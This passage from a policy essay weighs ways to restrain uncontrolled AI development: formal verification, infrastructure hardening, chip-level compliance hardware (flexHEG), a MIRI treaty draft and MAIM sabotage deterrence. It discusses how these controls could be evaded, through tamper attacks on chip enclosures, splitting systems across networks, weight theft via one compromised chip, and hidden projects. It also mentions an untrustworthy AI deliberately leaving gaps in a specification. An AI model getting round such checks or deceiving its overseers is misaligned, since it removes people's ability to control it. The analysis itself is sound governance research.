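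Computers should be the easiest case because people designed them to follow rules, but according to ARIA's call, the behaviour of a processor's instructions is usually described only in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose. Ambiguities in that prose come to light when two manufacturers read it differently. A virus infecting a human body is a harder case, because no such manual exists for it.

Engineers who want to stop a DNA synthesis machine from making pathogens could prove that its software checks every order against a list of dangerous sequences, but not that the list includes every sequence that would make people ill. Biologists do not know all of them, and a capable AI might design new ones. ARIA accepts the same limit in one of its example projects, which would prove that every output of an AI passes through a series of safety checks, without claiming that the checks recognise everything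 harmful.

A supporter can reply that the limited proof is still valuable, because someone who wanted to make a known pathogen would have to build another machine or find a sequence missing from the list, and both take skill. A proof could also cover a range of possible behaviours, as in the power grid model, but in biology a range wide enough to be safe may be too wide to allow a useful proof.

For scientific models, such as models of epidemics, Ammann suggests changing the aim of verification "from correctness to consistency". A consistent model does not contradict itself or the evidence given to it, but the epidemic may still take a different course. Checking for consistency would help officials spot errors in their reasoning before they ordered a lockdown, but it would not block an engineered disease the way a firewall blocks a forged message.

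Separately, the British government announced £100 million in October 2026 for an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats. Detection gives doctors time to respond, but it cannot guarantee that they will respond fast enough.

### Hardening against faster attackers

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. According to ARIA's call, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. Another Anthropic model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

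Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. Ammann (2026) supports this in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* but expects defenders to fall behind anyway. Better tools for finding flaws help attackers and defenders about equally, but only defenders have to install repairs in old systems that cannot easily stop running. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used across the web. Hospitals and water supplies may not be able to shut down their systems in the same way.

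The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests powerful models before their release, has found that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete on its own has been doubling within months. If it doubled every six months, for example, it would grow almost sixfold during the 15 months of ARIA's cybersecurity projects and about 500-fold over the four and a half years that HACMS took.

A proof that a program has no memory errors stays true however skilled attackers become, whereas a repaired program becomes less safe as they get better at finding its remaining flaws. But attackers may reach unprotected systems before defenders do.

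Verification has been too slow for that. Fisher and colleagues report that the seL4 microkernel, about 10,000 lines of code, took two person-years to design and write and another 11 to prove correct. ARIA expects to fund teams of two to four people. At seL4's pace, three people could verify about 300 lines during a six-week building period, so they would have to work roughly 30 times faster to verify a program of seL4's size in that time.

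AI may make this possible. On a benchmark of 12,504 specifications cited in ARIA's call, ordinary language models produced verified programs for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. Ammann adds that a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, and prove that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original.

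These results are impressive, but the benchmark supplied the specifications, and zlib's main requirement fits in a sentence, unlike the requirements for a power company's network. Fisher and colleagues think seL4 needed more effort than the CompCert compiler partly because it is much harder to state what a microkernel should do. As AI takes over the search for proofs, people will spend more time deciding what to prove.

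AI can help write specifications too, but no checker can detect whether a specification leaves out something its authors would have wanted. An untrustworthy AI that helped write one could leave a gap on purpose. According to the second thesis, the value of AI help still depends on how aligned and reliable the models are, and it is an open question whether they will remain steerable through 2030. Developers of ungated AI therefore also matter to the hardening plan because defenders will probably rely on their models.

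### Who would have to install it

Ammann compares the task to the repairs that thousands of teams made to computers before the year 2000. Those teams had a fixed deadline, but nobody knows when a serious AI attack will come, so many owners will be tempted to wait.

The owner of a system also pays for its protection, while other people receive much of the benefit. Suppose a verified firewall costs a water company £100,000 a year and prevents an attack that would otherwise have a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. The attack would cost the company £2 million and the public £50 million. The firewall is worth £520,000 a year in total but only £20,000 to the company, which would sensibly refuse to buy it.

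Fisher and colleagues saw this difficulty in 2017. They thought some industries would probably never pay for full proofs of correctness unless regulation, liability or insurance required it. If the water company were liable for all the damage from an attack, it would have a reason to buy the firewall without a government order, as long as it could afford to pay for that damage. Governments can also act as customers. HACMS's leaders hoped that military contracts would start requiring proofs, and that the contractors would then use their new skills in civilian products such as pacemakers.

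ARIA relies mainly on voluntary adoption. It looks for components that owners can easily add to existing systems, and may take back commercial rights from a team that has taken no steps towards deployment within a year of finishing. Hardening shared software could spread protection faster than persuading each owner to adopt new components. If the maintainers of Android replaced a vulnerable component with a verified one, millions of people could receive it in an ordinary update.

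This will not reach all the old equipment in power stations and water works, where owners have to plan each change around keeping the plant running. Voluntary adoption might be enough to reduce everyday crime, since every protected company is one fewer victim, but preventing a national catastrophe is harder. If 90 per cent of a country's 1,000 water companies installed the firewall, an attacker who wanted to poison one town could choose among the other 100. Nearly complete coverage of the systems whose failure would do the most damage seems unlikely without compulsory standards or strict liability.

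Such standards would be much less intrusive than worldwide compute limits. A government would require power station owners to install verified software, as it already requires them to meet other safety rules, and would not need to search anyone's computers for secret training runs. Owners would have to comply, but no central authority would control AI. Each country could adopt the standards alone and would benefit from doing so, though it would still care about its neighbours' standards because attacks could come through poorly protected foreign networks.

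The hardening plan works only if the owners of critical infrastructure and the maintainers of widely used software join, but it does not require AI developers to take part. Independent attackers can test the software and anyone can check it by reading the published proofs, but nobody monitors outside developers. National regulators could compel owners in their own territory to join, but the plan gives no one power over a developer that refuses to cooperate. A single successful outside developer would find it harder to black out a country through its computers, but could still cause a global catastrophe by releasing an engineered disease, persuading the people who run the protected systems, or using a weapon that does not need to get through a firewall.

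## Compliance built into AI chips

Stronger infrastructure does not limit what outside developers can build. But every developer of advanced AI needs chips, and very few factories can make the best ones. If those chips ran large jobs only when the jobs met agreed rules, a gatekeeper could enforce its requirements on developers who had never accepted them.

Dalrymple devised a system for this purpose, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It surrounds an AI chip with security equipment that lets the owner prove what the chip has been doing and can also block forbidden work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues including Dalrymple and Ammann, is the first part of a three-part study commissioned by ARIA. According to an earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), governments can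 impose safety rules effectively only if they can give an assurance that no credible attempt to flout them would succeed.

### How the device works

Suppose a developer is training a model on 10,000 chips under a rule that no model may use more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Each AI chip has a second processor beside it, called the guarantee processor, which has access to all the data and instructions going in and out. During training, the chips pass partial results to one another. The guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to each result, recording the total computation that went into it. If a group of chips spends 10²⁵ FLOP combining two results that took 3 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵, the new receipt records 8 × 10²⁵. The processors also have to track where each operation came from to avoid counting shared work twice.

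The chips block any operation that would take total compute over the limit. When training ends, the developer can use a receipt to show a rival government that the model used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or the model's design.

A developer might try to disconnect the guarantee processor, so both processors sit inside a sealed metal case full of sensors. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, Dalrymple suggests using cameras, heat sensors and radio equipment that can detect millimetre-sized changes in the case. The sensors send a constant all-clear signal. If it stops, stored electric charge burns out millions of microscopic fuses in the AI chip, which Dalrymple thinks would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to repair. The device also erases the secret key it uses to sign receipts, so a thief cannot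 forge them.

The rules will need to change as AI does. New rules arrive as firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, and the guarantee processor installs them only if the right parties have signed them cryptographically. Each version expires after a set period, such as three months, and the chip then stops working until its owner installs the next one. Expiry works better than an order to shut down because an owner could block such an order but could not forge a renewal.

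FlexHEGs can be limited to verification, so that owners may run whatever they like and can prove what they have run. Others must then decide how to respond to those who refuse to provide proof. Owners could also irrevocably bind their chips to a rule for a fixed period. Both versions suit rivals who want to reassure each other. A developer with no interest in reassuring anyone would decline both, so only enforced rules could restrain an unwilling outsider.

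### Hardware that requires a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose stricter hardware that would run only code that carries a mathematical proof that it meets human requirements. They argue that this is the only path to AGI that guarantees safety and control. As in Dalrymple's architecture, the AI that writes the code can be inscrutable.

Exceeding a limit on computation is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A proof could rule out a particular harm, but it would need a safety specification and a world model, as the gatekeeper does, while flexHEGs can start with crude rules and improve them later. Dalrymple imagines several layers of checks. A model that exceeds a computation limit has to take tests of its abilities, and if it does too well, it has to face automated attempts to get round its safeguards. If those attempts succeed, the developer must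 find another way to make the model safe, such as the gatekeeper.

Either kind of hardware could therefore impose the gatekeeper on someone who never chose it. For example, a company might train a powerful AI to run power grids in a country that has not adopted Safeguarded AI. Its flexHEG chips would test the AI during training and encrypt its weights so that only other flexHEG chips could run it, and those chips would require a valid safety proof. The company would have to satisfy the gatekeeper or do without the AI, even though it had signed no agreement.

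A milder rule could limit how fast a model runs. Dalrymple also suggests a fixed supply of permits, like taxi medallions, to limit how many copies of a powerful model can run at once. He says society might cope with the equivalent of 50,000 geniuses, but 10 billion would overwhelm it.

However, a chip can check only the computations it runs. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI that looks for weaknesses in software. The computation is the same whether the user intends to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. A chip could check a proof about a grid controller, but it could not establish that the world model matched the real grid, or that the operator had connected the controller to the equipment the proof described.

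Nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose assistant is safe, so chips that required a full safety proof for everything they ran would in effect ban such assistants. Dalrymple does not want that ban. He accepts that Safeguarded AI could not produce a general replacement for an office worker, and he would require it only for models above a certain level of danger.

Developers could also get around limits by splitting a large system into several networks and passing questions between them outside the protected chips. Each network might obey the rules even though the whole system did not. Petrie and colleagues expect this to reduce performance, and suggest requiring developers to report what each network is for. That requirement would help much less with a company that is trying to deceive its regulator than with one that reports honestly.

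### Chips already sold

A mandate would take years to affect most of the world's computing power. As an illustration, suppose that total AI computing capacity grows 2.5 times a year and that all existing chips stay in use. After t years, chips made before the mandate would account for this share of the total:

1 / 2.5ᵗ

After three years the share would be about 6 per cent. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, it would be about 30 per cent.

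The growth rates here are assumptions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) uses Epoch AI's data on Nvidia chips to estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. With growth of 2.5 times a year, the older chips' share would by then have fallen to 8 to 3 per cent. Manufacturers would also need roughly one to four years to build flexHEGs into their designs, so the whole transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years.

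Adding equipment to existing chips would be quicker. One option is to replace the part that connects a chip to the network with a version that also acts as the guarantee processor. Changing only the firmware would be quicker still, but the protection would be no better than the security already on the chip.

A fall in the old chips' share of the total can give a false sense of progress, because the chips themselves still exist. If a mandate had begun when the world had the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch counted, all of them could still be running when they made up only 6 per cent of the total. The cluster of 10,000 described earlier would need only about 0.05 per cent of these old chips.

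In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose taking a census of existing chips and recalling some to fit them with the new equipment. They expect good coverage because a few multinational companies own most of the chips, but admit that governments could falsify records to hide a secret data centre.

They also argue that the leftover chips matter less than it seems. Whatever makes small clusters more capable usually makes large ones more capable too, so developers with the most computing power should stay ahead and can use their lead to build defences. The rules would then only have to cover the frontier as it moves. This argument is fair where a better AI can reliably stop a weaker one, but a better AI may not help in time against a disease that spreads before anyone can produce a vaccine.

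### Makers outside the scheme

The scheme's strongest point is that chip factories are hard to duplicate. Dalrymple told the Future of Life Institute that a separate supply chain would be too expensive for anyone to realistically build in the next five to ten years. He expects companies to accept flexHEGs in return for access to the best chips. The scheme would still need inspectors in every factory that makes frontier chips, to confirm that no chip leaves without the device.

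A country that makes its own chips could withdraw by producing unprotected ones. Aarne and Petrie think this would happen gradually enough for others to respond, and point out that no country has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. But the American export ban gives China a strong reason to build one, and a mandate would strengthen that reason if China had no say over the rules. Five to ten years is also not very long compared with the time the mandate would take.

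Companies are unlikely to fit the device out of goodwill. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would ordinarily find an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent a significant burden, and might tolerate about 5 per cent if regulation required it. This safety tax is small compared with the cost of proving that a system is safe, but it still gives a manufacturer a reason to leave the device out if its competitors do.

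### Opening the box

The enclosure has to withstand governments, which have skilled engineers and can buy as many chips as they need for practice. Petrie and Aarne describe an existing attack on firmware in which the attacker briefly disturbs a chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks a signature. This can make an unprotected device accept a forged signature.

Dalrymple is confident about most of the engineering but calls tamper detection "more of an open question". He says the hardware industry largely gave up on it 15 or 20 years ago, though sensors have improved since then. But hackers from national laboratories might convince him within a year or two that nobody can make an enclosure that resists tampering by a state.

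Someone could also sabotage chips in the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose sending about one in every 1,000 finished devices for detailed examination. As with Shavit's random inspections, the chance of catching a saboteur rises with the number of chips sabotaged, so the protection depends on how many chips the attacker's goal requires. The second and third quantities in the table are illustrative.

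| Attacker's aim | Compromised chips needed | Chance of sampling at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Steal one powerful model | 1 | 0.1% |
| Run a forbidden model on a small scale | 100 | about 10% |
| Train a large forbidden model | 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

The sample would protect very well against large-scale sabotage but hardly at all against the theft of a model. A thief might need only one compromised chip to extract the weights, and could then copy them to ordinary hardware. Aarne and Petrie add other safeguards, such as sending chips to customers at random, so that a saboteur could not easily choose which data centre received a compromised chip. But a government that already hosts a powerful model in its own data centre could wait until the chips arrived and attack one there.

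Dalrymple originally hoped to avoid any tracking of chips. The device would check its own work without reporting its location or activity. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not work this way, because nobody should trust untested enclosures without occasional inspections, and inspectors need a register of owners and locations. Early versions would therefore need some of the monitoring the scheme was meant to replace.

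### Small runs and ordinary hardware

The designers leave small computers alone. Dalrymple wants a "safe harbour" for computations too small to cause a catastrophe, so that no later change to the rules could forbid them. Petrie and colleagues suggest always allowing small clusters with slow outside connections, because the slow connections would make it impractical to combine them into a large cluster.

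Gaming hardware is a harder case, because Nvidia's best gaming chips are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data centre chips. Aarne and Petrie would still exempt them, because a large company or government that stockpiled them would probably attract attention, and a small group could always use the millions that people already own. Aarne and Petrie rely on the police and intelligence services to deal with small groups, and on encryption to stop those groups from getting the most powerful models. Encryption does not protect models whose weights developers have already published.

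How safe this is depends on what a small cluster can eventually do. Dalrymple is optimistic because he thinks algorithms will soon stop improving quickly. He estimates that a human brain performs 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP during childhood, and he doubts that algorithms can become more than about 100 times as efficient as the brain.

Even so, by his lower figure, 10²³ FLOP could be enough to match a human brain's learning. If an H100 again sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100 of them could do this in about a month. His higher figure gives 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take them nine and a half months. An AI with the learning of one person might not be very dangerous on its own, but its owner could run many copies. Dalrymple's limit on algorithms may therefore come too late to prevent dangerous training in small data centres.

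### Who signs the rules

Whoever signs a chip's firmware updates controls the chip. Many devices already accept only firmware that their manufacturer has signed, so the manufacturer would have this control by default, and its home government could tell the manufacturer how to use it. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware might make existing chips depend on regular permission from the manufacturer or a regulator. One government could then switch off data centres in other countries by withholding permission, which would give those countries a strong reason to look for other chips.

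Aarne and Petrie prefer a small group of major states or blocs, all of which must sign any change to the rules. Smaller countries could share one signature. Requiring every signature would make it hard for one government to use the rules against its enemies, but the member least worried about AI would decide how strict the rules could become. If changes instead needed seven of ten votes, the other members could outvote a country with three votes and restrict a type of chip used mainly by that country, so powerful countries would probably insist on a veto.

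If the rules expire and every member has to sign the next version, any one member could shut down the world's AI chips by refusing. The members could allow a single signature to extend the old rules, but then a government might publicly sign stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones in its own data centres. Requiring a majority to approve an extension would make this harder. With only three members, however, two could threaten to let the rules lapse unless the third gave them what they wanted.

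Enforcement also makes cheating more rewarding for anyone who can get away with it. Aarne and Petrie model two blocs that have agreed to restrain AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning a race is worth w, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and the first bloc to defect has a probability q of winning if there is no catastrophe. The agreement is stable as long as

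w(1 − p)q < 1

If w is 1.5 and p is 10 per cent, defection is worthwhile only when q is above 74 per cent. If w is 2, that threshold falls to 56 per cent.

When chips only verify compliance, a bloc that catches its rival cheating can start racing immediately, which keeps q close to one half. When chips enforce the rules, the honest bloc's hardware holds it back while the cheater pulls ahead. A state that found a software flaw affecting every flexHEG could remove the limits on its own chips and then refuse to sign any change to the rules binding everyone else. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable between states, which is a difficulty for a plan that needs enforcement to deal with unwilling developers.

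### Whether a quorum is a central authority

Supporters can argue that a quorum spreads power, because no member could change the rules alone and even the strongest would have to obey rules it had already signed. The chips would treat every owner alike, and small computations would stay unrestricted. Aarne and Petrie add that if governments came to see AI as no less dangerous than nuclear weapons, they would control it anyway, probably with less privacy and less international agreement.

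These protections matter most to the countries whose signatures count. A developer in any other country would have to obey rules that its government had no power to block, and its chips would stop working if it refused an update. The members could also agree to make the rules much harsher. Dalrymple would like the chips to reject abusive changes automatically, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this, because nobody has a precise enough definition of abuse. They also see little guarantee that the people who write the rules would limit their own power.

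A quorum that enforces rules on nearly all advanced chips is a central authority as defined here, because its members act as one when they sign and use the chips to monitor and compel developers. Its authority would be narrow, with strong checks between its members. A quorum that only verified compliance would not have this power, but it would leave unwilling outsiders as free as before.

### Prototypes and location laws

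Engineers have built parts of the system. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside, and two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, working on reliable records of how developers train their models. In his February 2025 talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple divided the remaining work into six problems and said that not all of them were completely solved. He told the Future of Life Institute that about 20 excellent engineers could combine the necessary technologies in 12 to 18 months. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a publicly funded research programme.

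Checking a chip's location is much simpler. A trusted computer sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer unless someone copies the chip's secret key into another device near the trusted computer. A tamper-proof enclosure therefore helps here too. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this method on Nvidia H100s.

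American legislators want to make such checks compulsory for exports. A House bill from May 2025 would require advanced chips to have location verification before export, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would give exporters 180 days to comply and require them to report any diversion or tampering. It would add stronger protections later.

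The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The week before, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Neither chamber had passed the act by 15 July, when *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to include it in the annual defence bill, whose fate was still uncertain.

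The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. This concern applies more strongly to flexHEGs, which would have access to the chip's data and could disable the chip.

The proposed law would give much weaker control than a flexHEG. It might reveal that a smuggler had moved a chip to another country, but not what the chip was computing there. It would also leave the power with one government and do nothing about ungated AI built inside the United States.

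For flexHEGs to restrain outside developers, every country able to make frontier chips would have to join, perhaps through a treaty requiring the devices. Any developer that bought new chips would then come under the rules, whether or not it agreed with them. The devices would monitor developers' work, while inspectors checked factories and samples of chips and intelligence agencies looked for hidden stocks. But the signatory states could not compel a developer that used old chips, gaming hardware or devices it had learned to open. One such developer could train a dangerous model, or steal a leading one through a single compromised chip, and either could lead to a global catastrophe if defences elsewhere were too weak.

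## State enforcement: a treaty ban and the threat of sabotage

Only a state could stop a developer that evades a worldwide chip mandate. The state could use the law on its own territory and pressure or force abroad. Researchers have described two approaches. In one, states ban dangerous AI development by treaty and enforce the ban even on countries that refuse to sign. In the other, there is no treaty, and each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that might give its owner control of the world.

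The treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the full draft. The drafters want to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades.

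### What the treaty would forbid

The drafters would prefer to limit what AI can do, but they limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
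| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

These limits are strict. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) mentions an estimate that developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Companies could keep running those models under supervision but could not train successors on that scale.

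The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would keep registers, coordinate inspections and revise the limits. In an emergency its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

Each country would have 120 days to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

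The drafters chose 16 H100s because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore train small models but would need a long time to train a forbidden one. As with the limits in the 2023 plan, this protection would weaken if training kept getting more efficient. At the drafters' rate of threefold improvement a year, after four years the same 16 chips would need only nine days to train a model that once took two years.

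To prevent this, the treaty also restricts research. Governments would have to ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and could not fund, publish or teach it. The ban would also cover research on better AI chips and on ways to train one model across many small sites. Applied research, such as work on medical diagnosis, could continue. The drafters dislike restricting research, but they argue that without these limits, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to police those instead.

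American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, which is few enough to monitor. But they concede that a handful of researchers working on a different kind of AI with common hardware might escape notice. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that it is also difficult to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

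The treaty would also restrict the gatekeeper's developers. A power grid controller might count as industrial automation, but a new general model for drafting world models and searching for proofs could easily exceed the limit. Its developers would need an exemption that neither Washington nor Beijing vetoed, or would have to use older models. They would gain time but lose some of the tools they had expected to use.

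### Countries that refuse to sign

The drafters estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. A treaty between the two countries would therefore delay superintelligence only briefly unless they could also stop everyone else.

Pressure on countries outside the treaty would begin with trade. Members could buy AI chips, while non-members would normally get neither chips nor the machines to make them. Sanctions, visa bans and asset seizures could follow. Members would not have to take part, but they would promise to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against development elsewhere.

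If these measures failed, or in an emergency, a member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions. It could sabotage a data centre with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the building. It would have to limit harm to civilians, explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the danger was over. The draft forbids using such an attack to take territory or change a government.

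They base this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one in any ordinary sense. Members would also agree not to treat each other's measured attacks as aggression, but a country outside the treaty would not have agreed to this and could respond as it would to any other bombing.

Enforcement is hardest against China and the United States, the two countries that run the treaty. The council can order a surprise inspection or declare a violation only by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. The treaty partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence operations and by letting any member take Protective Actions without the council's prior approval. If either country cheated and used its veto, the other could abandon the treaty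 or attack, so the ban would ultimately rest on a threat of sabotage between the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

A country that left the treaty openly would not be free to build superintelligence either. It would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the council may act to ensure that it does not keep the means to do so. The council could probably impose this on a small country, but not on either of its own two members, since that member could veto the measures and again leave force as the only remedy.

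### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the threat of sabotage the main safeguard. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The argument for deterrence by sabotage starts with two outcomes that rival states would fear. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might overpower every other state, and if it lost control of the system, everyone might die. Its rivals could accept neither outcome, so they would disable the project before it finished. A government that expected this would have little reason to start the project.

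A rival state would start with espionage. If it found a dangerous project, it could covertly sabotage it by having an insider tamper with the training data or hackers introduce faults that looked like ordinary breakdowns. The next step would be an open cyberattack on the data centre's chips or power supply. The rival could then bomb the data centre and, as a last resort, threaten things the other state valued more than its AI.

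A threat like this could easily start a war, so Hendrycks and his co-authors set conditions for keeping it stable. Each government has to know the steps in advance and believe that the other is ready to take them. Otherwise it might mistake an attack on one data centre for the start of an invasion. They say governments should develop cyberattacks that can disable AI projects, so that they have less reason to use missiles, and should put large data centres far from cities. Governments also need a way to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI, perhaps through inspections. A gatekeeper's certificates could help with this, though not with a second, hidden project.

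MAIM is compulsion, because the state under threat has not agreed to any limit. It does not create a central authority as long as rival states monitor and make threats separately and none of them can control the rest. But if Washington and Beijing agreed on which projects to attack, smaller countries would face a bloc that could monitor and compel them, even without a treaty.

### When the threat would be believable

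A simple illustration shows what the threat depends on. Suppose a rival thinks that a project has a probability p of bringing a disaster that would cost it L. An attack would stop the project with probability s and would cost the attacker C, including any retaliation. The attack is worthwhile if

s × p × L > C

If L is 100, C is 10 and an attack has an even chance of success, the rival attacks once p is above 20 per cent. If retaliation raised C to 40, the rival would wait until p was above 80 per cent. Nuclear-armed states can retaliate very severely, and they are also the states most likely to make a serious bid for superintelligence.

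Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, objects that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear red line, which AI development lacks. AI systems improve gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. In Wildeford's example, a company might put the danger of its new model at 10 per cent while a foreign intelligence agency put it at 25 per cent. The agency's government would then attack a project whose owners thought they were well within the limit. A government could just as easily wait so long for proof that the project finished first.

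Hendrycks and colleagues are especially worried about AI that conducts AI research without people, since it could compress years of progress into a short time. Governments could make such research the red line. This would be more definite than a line set at some general level of intelligence, but laboratories hand work over to AI one task at a time, so an outsider would struggle to tell when the research no longer needed people.

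Deterrence also requires states to see one another's progress, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) maintains is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Satellites can find a huge data centre but not a better algorithm. If a rival has a 60 per cent chance of finding a project in time and a 50 per cent chance of then stopping it, the project still succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A government that wanted superintelligence badly enough would accept those odds unless discovery also brought some other penalty.

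MIRI's *Refining MAIM* makes explicit that any enforced halt depends on there being a level of progress that others can detect and at which stopping a project prevents smarter-than-human AI. If the last steps are quick or need little hardware, no such level may exist.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the proponents' reply that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommended, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. This is a good answer to people who reject MAIM because it is dangerous, since rivals without agreed rules might be more dangerous still. It does not address undetected projects, because states cannot threaten projects they have not found.

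A state could also bury its data centre to protect it. If that cut the chance of a successful attack from 50 to 10 per cent, the rival in the illustration would gain nothing by attacking, even if it were certain of disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that a large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and would be very expensive and difficult to cool. Before it opened, rivals could sabotage its construction, recruit insiders or threaten the owner's other assets.

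Their answer is convincing for enormous frontier clusters, but as training becomes cheaper, a state could spread its project over many modest buildings and would not need a bunker. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that attackers might also strike the energy infrastructure that frontier training needs, but a small cluster can run on an ordinary commercial power supply.

Sabotage may also have to be repeated. MIRI cites Iran as a precedent for the treaty's Protective Actions. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon, wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and in June 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The first attack delayed Iran's program but clearly did not end it. Uranium enrichment also needs large industrial plants, which are harder to hide than software.

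MAIM, like the bargains between states, would do little to stop terrorists or an escaped AI. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore add a policy of non-proliferation, under which states would track advanced chips, guard the weights of powerful models and build safeguards into publicly available AI. Rival powers could cooperate on this because terrorists and escaped AIs threaten them all. MAIM also gives each government a reason to restrain companies at home, since a reckless laboratory could provoke an attack on its host country. But threatening to bomb somebody else's data centre would not stop a group that has already copied a dangerous model.

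### If anyone could cause devastation

The best-known argument that a world full of such groups would need much more policing comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) proposes that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from committing crimes, no effective body governs the world as a whole, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would welcome mass destruction.

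*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* describes Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls represent technologies that are useful or have mixed effects, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

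One of his examples is "easy nukes". Physicists found that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories. If common household materials had been enough, one angry person could have destroyed a city, and punishing people afterwards would not have prevented it. The police would have had to stop every attempt in advance.

The risk depends heavily on how many people have the means to destroy civilisation. Suppose one adult in ten million would do it given the means. If a thousand people have the means, and they are as destructive as the average adult, the chance that one of them is willing is about one in 10,000. If 100 million people have the means, about ten of them will be willing.

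Bostrom also considers cases in which rational states harm one another. A new weapon might give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, or a profitable process might do damage that everybody shares. Policing individuals would not solve these problems, because states would be causing them. States would need some form of global governance to enforce an agreement. Ungated AI could create both kinds of vulnerability, since governments could race one another at first and small groups could obtain similar systems later.

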